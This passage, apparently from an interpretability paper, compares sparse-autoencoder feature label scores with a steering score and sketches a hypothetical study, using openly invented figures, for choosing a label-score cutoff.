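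For the steering score, the researchers took 100 labelled features from each SAE and turned each one up while the language model followed ordinary instructions. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the labelled concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The researchers used five instructions to choose the best steering strength for each feature and another five to score it.

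The table gives the Kendall correlations between the two scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

| SAEs compared | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | .30 | .16 to .42 |
| The 15 with about 50 active features per token | .54 | .16 to .87 |
| The 15 with about 520 active features per token | −.22 | −.59 to .16 |
| All 90, after choosing features likely to steer well | .08 | −.06 to .22 |

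The correlation of .30 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to justify choosing an SAE by its interpretability score alone. Some of the correlation may also come from the labels, because the steering score depends on whether the labelled concept appears in the output. A wrong label can therefore lower both scores even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect.

For the last row, the researchers kept only features that greatly changed how confident the model was about its next word. This more than doubled the average steering score for each language model, to between .29 and .40 out of 2. Among these features, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was better for steering in only about 54% of pairs. The fall in the correlation from .30 to .08 is less certain than it looks, because the two intervals overlap. The researchers also tried several groups of features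 for each SAE and kept the best result, so the steering scores partly reflect luck, which could weaken the correlation. Still, someone who wants to steer a model would do better to measure a feature's effect on the output than to require a high label score.

These results can't provide a label cutoff, because they compare averages for whole SAEs. That would take a study of individual labels across the full range of scores. People would use each label for a particular task without seeing its score, and a comparison group would do the task without labels, for the same reason that label scores need a baseline that ignores the label. The results might look like these invented ones:

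| Detection score | Labels tested | Labels that were right for the task |
|---|---|---|
| .50 to .60 | 100 | 35% |
| .60 to .70 | 100 | 52% |
| .70 to .80 | 100 | 68% |
| Above .80 | 100 | 86% |

If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, a label needs better than an even chance of being right, and a cutoff of .70 would be safe. If a wrong label does four times as much harm, the label needs better than an 80% chance. Only labels scoring above .80 might qualify, and even that is uncertain, because the interval around their 86% accuracy runs from about 78% to 91%. If the harm is nineteen times as great, no score would be high enough, and users would have to check every label. The researchers would also need to confirm any cutoff on new features, since they chose it after seeing the results.

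A study like this would also reduce the need for a separate reliability minimum. Random error in the scores mixes good and bad labels in every row, so the percentages would differ less from row to row. If the scores were mostly noise, the share of correct labels would be nearly the same at every score, and no label cutoff would help.
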